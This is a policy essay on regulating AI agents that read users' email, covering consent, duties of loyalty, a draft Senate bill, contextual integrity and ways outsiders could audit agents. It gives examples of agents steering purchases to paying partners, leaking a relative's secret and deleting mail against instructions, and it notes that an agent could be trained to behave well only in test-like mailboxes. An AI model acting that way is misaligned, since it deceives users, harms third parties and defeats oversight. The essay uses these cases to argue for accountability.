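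Making companies pay for the harm they cause also protects users regardless of what they were thinking. Cofone points out that companies don't bear all the costs of misusing data, so they use too much of it. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a user $2,000 of harm, an expected cost of $10. A safeguard costing $3 per user would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected cost to $2. The company saves $3 by leaving out the safeguard if users bear the harm, but saves $5 overall by including it if the company has to pay for the harm. Users don't need to know these figures, but someone has to be able to trace the harm to the agent.

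### Solove's weak licence

Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for the usual approach, in which the law gives people notices and rights and leaves the decisions to them. His *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) argues that this approach relies too heavily on consent. One reason is that privacy harms build up across many decisions, so people can't assess them one at a time. Another is the workload, which Cofone illustrates with an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 201 hours, about five working weeks. But Solove also thought that letting the state decide would take away people's freedom to choose, and he called this conflict the consent dilemma.

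Solove's later paper, *Murky Consent* (2024), keeps a role for consent but proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as doubtful, so that it gives a company only a weak and limited licence to use data. The paper attaches four duties to that licence, which would work roughly as follows for a mailbox.

- The company must ask in a way that matches the risk. One tap might be enough to search for a receipt, while the power to delete without approval would call for a warning and a pause.
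- It must not thwart reasonable expectations. If people wouldn't expect the company to train AI on their email, a new sentence in the privacy policy wouldn't make it lawful.
- It must put the user's interests before its own.
- It must not expose the user or society to unreasonable risk. Solove notes that people can consent to fighting fires for a living but not to buying tainted food.

Solove also argues that clearer consent can make matters worse, because a company that has recorded a user's consent may feel entitled to do more with the data. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and a company with a vague policy may feel just as entitled. Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, an invited response, looks instead for ways to make consent more meaningful. The two approaches are compatible, because a better permission screen can improve the user's decision even if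 the law limits what the company may do with that consent.

### What a loyal agent would do

Solove's third duty comes from the law on fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who hold power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that companies that hold people's data should have similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed a duty of loyalty for privacy law.

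A duty of loyalty suits AI agents better than it suits most websites, because an agent acts for its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user stays within her budget and never learns that she overpaid. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

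*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) would place a legal duty on the companies that develop and run agents, because software can't owe a duty or pay damages. Those companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and stop it from steering users towards partners against the users' interests. They could use a user's data only to carry out that user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. High-stakes actions would need the user's approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to create such a duty, and they want Congress to start with sectors such as health and finance. A mailbox agent doesn't fit neatly into that plan, because it handles test results and bank statements but belongs to neither sector.

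The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would go further. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it went to the Commerce Committee. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would bar agents from acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also ban using, sharing or keeping the user's data for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale. No contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" could waive these duties.

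The draft defines "user data" as information linked to "a specific person", who needn't be the user, so the ban on selling user data or using it for advertising would also cover test results that a user's sister emailed her. The ban on foreseeable harm mentions only harm to the user. An agent that embarrassed the sister while doing the user's errand might therefore comply with it.

In 2019, law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company can't be loyal to users while its directors answer to shareholders who profit from the users' data. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that hospitals and financial firms already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders. This balancing works best where the company earns its money from the person it serves. A company that earns its money from advertising could always argue that relevant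 adverts are good for people, so a general duty of loyalty would probably need a specific ban alongside it.

### A secret at a family lunch

Loyalty also fails to protect people the agent doesn't serve. Suppose a man emails his sister that he has lost his job and asks her not to tell their parents. While arranging a family lunch, her agent tells their mother that he can come on any weekday now that he is out of work. The agent has permission to read the mailbox and write to the family. It is pursuing the sister's aim, and no company has used the email for advertising or training.

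Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. On this theory, privacy means that information flows in line with the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms depend on five things:

- whom the information is about (the brother)
- who sends it (the sister, through her agent)
- who receives it (their mother)
- what kind of information it is (news about his job)
- the terms on which he shared it (in confidence).

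Changing one of them can make the message acceptable. If the agent had told their mother that he is now a vegetarian, it would have helped her plan the lunch. If it had put his free weekdays in the sister's own calendar, his secret would have been safe. A user can't express these distinctions in an account grant, which lists powers such as reading and sending.

A rule built on this theory would forbid an agent from passing on information in ways that the user or the correspondent wouldn't reasonably expect. But companies can change expectations by ignoring them for long enough. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. If people stop confiding in relatives who use agents, for example, family email serves one of its purposes less well, even if the practice has become normal.

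There is some evidence that existing norms carry over, since participants in Guo and colleagues' study accepted messages from an AI assistant about as readily overall as messages from people. But their answers varied a lot between scenarios. A regulator could condemn the message about the brother's job with some confidence, but many cases would be harder to judge.

### Rules that someone could check

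These ideas lead to fairly specific rules for an agent with access to a mailbox.

| Rule | Could the user waive it? | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| No use of email for advertising, sale or the company's own profiling | No | Plant invented interests in test mailboxes and look for matching adverts |
| Open only the messages the task needs | Yes, by asking for a wider search | Compare the task with the mail host's record of what the agent opened |
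| Delete copies when the task ends | Only for notes she chooses to keep | Inspect the company's storage, and ask the agent about planted messages later |
| No steering towards sellers that pay the company | No | Run the same purchase with and without a commission |
| No disclosures that the user or correspondent wouldn't expect | Only her own secrets, by approving the particular disclosure | Plant secrets and see where they turn up |
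| The company pays for harm from such disclosures | No | Use incident reports and the agent's record of its actions |

Test mailboxes are cheap because software can create the messages and set the tasks. If an agent leaks a planted secret in 1% of tasks, 300 tasks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it leaks in one task per 1,000, the same chance takes about 3,000 tasks. A company might train its agent to behave well in mailboxes that look like tests, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Inspectors would therefore also need records from real use, with users' permission or with the contents removed.

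The mail host's record of which messages an agent requests is useful because the agent's maker doesn't control it. When an outside agent reaches Gmail through a connector, Google can see which messages it requests. When the agent is Google's own, Google is both maker and host, so someone outside the company would have to check the requests.

Researchers have begun to build tests of loyalty. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a joint project with Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, to make agents act in the consumer's interest. People from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa attended its second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a framework that the Stanford initiative commissioned, provides methods and a dataset for testing loyalty that an outsider can observe.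 Such tests should suit the commission rule well, because anyone can find the cheaper offer. Deletion is much harder to verify from outside, because even if an agent can't answer a question about an old email, its maker may still have a copy.

Warner's draft would let independent bodies certify agents, and a certified company would count as compliant unless someone proved otherwise. A body couldn't get most of its revenue from any single agent company or large platform, but it could get 20% from each of five of them, which would leave it dependent on the industry it inspects.

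Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to tell the FTC about harmful incidents, such as an agent deleting email against instructions. These reports would help the regulator and improve the notices Cofone wants. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of connected mailboxes would give users a rough estimate of their risk, which no privacy policy now provides. The estimate would be too low because companies can't report leaks that nobody notices, but it would still help people compare agents.

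### Who pays for an unexpected disclosure?

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The June draft makes a company liable for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents, and otherwise requires it to take reasonable measures to prevent them. The company might therefore owe nothing for a single bad email. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley promoted a coming bill at a hearing on 30 September that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Most leaks from a mailbox aren't attacks, so that bill may not help with them either.

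Payment cards offer a partial model. American law caps what a cardholder owes for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, which gives banks a reason to look for fraud. An agent's mistake is harder to classify, because the user authorised the agent and may have given it a vague instruction. A workable rule could make the company pay when an agent discloses something an ordinary user wouldn't have expected it to, unless the user had approved that particular disclosure.

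Under such a rule, Shane Mac should have an easy claim, since nobody who connects a bank account expects their balance to appear in the company Slack. Matt Robb's case is less clear. A seller who lets an agent arrange pickups should probably expect it to give buyers the pickup address, but he wouldn't expect it to tell a buyer that he was at home when he was out. Usman, who made the wasted trip, would have a better claim than Robb.

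Few people would sue over a wasted trip. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that users can't see most breaches of loyalty, and that each breach does a user little harm. If a company's agent overcharges two million users by $5 each, the total harm is $10 million, but no single user has much reason to hire a lawyer, so a public regulator has to bring such cases. Warner's draft would help by counting every affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine.

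### What the limits would cost

Solove concedes that some people want to trade their data for discounts, and a ban takes that option away. He compares privacy rules with vehicle rules, under which people may ride motorcycles, which are much riskier than cars, but manufacturers must meet safety standards. This partly answers the complaint about paternalism, because the user can still have an agent and decide what it does. She does lose the right to trade access to her email for it, which would be a real restriction on her freedom if the mailbox held only her own secrets. But it also holds her brother's news and her sister's test results, which she has no right to trade.

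Users would pay part of the cost of a ban on advertising use. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's duties to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees. At $10 a month, the woman whose agent saves her $720 worth of time a year would still gain $600. At the same hourly rate, someone whose agent saves only 20 minutes a month gains about $80 a year, which is less than the $120 annual fee, and would do without it. Companies could reduce the cost to users by showing adverts that don't depend on anyone's email, although these would earn less.

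Deletion after each task has a different drawback. An agent that forgets everything has to find the dentist's address again each time and may repeat last month's mistake. Letting the user keep the agent's notes solves most of this if she can read them. "My dentist is on Mill Road" is useful and exposes nobody. The agent should delete a summary of her sister's illness when the task ends, unless the user has a continuing reason to keep it, such as driving her sister to treatment.

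Vague standards are harder to defend. Solove thinks companies should feel uneasy about using people's data, and he considers the uncertain validity of murky consent an advantage. But a large company can pay lawyers to argue that a 12-month memory is reasonable, while a small developer may drop a useful feature to be safe. Regulators could reduce this problem by adding a few fixed rules to the broad standard. For example, they could state that deleting copies within a day of finishing a task always complies, and judge longer periods case by case.

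Even clear rules favour large companies if compliance has a fixed cost. An audit that costs $500,000 a year comes to $50 per user for a company with 10,000 users and five cents for one with 10 million. Warner's June draft would require people who run an agent only for themselves to register with the FTC before the agent could use the official interfaces of large platforms. A more sensible rule would exempt them and scale audits to the number of mailboxes a company can reach.

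The draft would also require platforms with more than 50 million American users to admit outside agents on fair terms, give them access equivalent to what the platforms' own agents get, and keep fees in proportion to costs. This serves the privacy calculus, since people can hardly choose the best agent if their mail host blocks it. But when more agents have access, more companies could misuse it, so the access rules depend on the FTC enforcing the duties. The draft gives the FTC or a certification body 180 days to evaluate each registration, and agents that register by self-attestation could have read a great deal of email by then.

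### What users would still decide

The proposals disagree about what companies should be allowed to do with a user's consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow advertising and model training if the user gives informed consent, while Warner's draft would prohibit all secondary commercial use, even with consent. The first approach lets users who have thought about it decide for themselves, but it also encourages companies to ask on the setup screen, where resigned and hurried users will say yes.

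The stricter rule seems better for mailboxes, because the user can't consent for her correspondents and nobody can reliably separate her data from theirs. A separate opt-in would be reasonable for information she supplies about herself, such as clothing sizes or favourite airlines. The company should ask some weeks after she starts using the agent, and the agent should work just as well if she refuses.

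Within such limits, the user would still choose whether to have an agent, which accounts it can enter, what it may do without asking and which notes it keeps. Her consent can also make a disclosure expected. An agent would normally break the rules by sending her medical history to a stranger, but not if the stranger is her new doctor and she asked the agent to send it.
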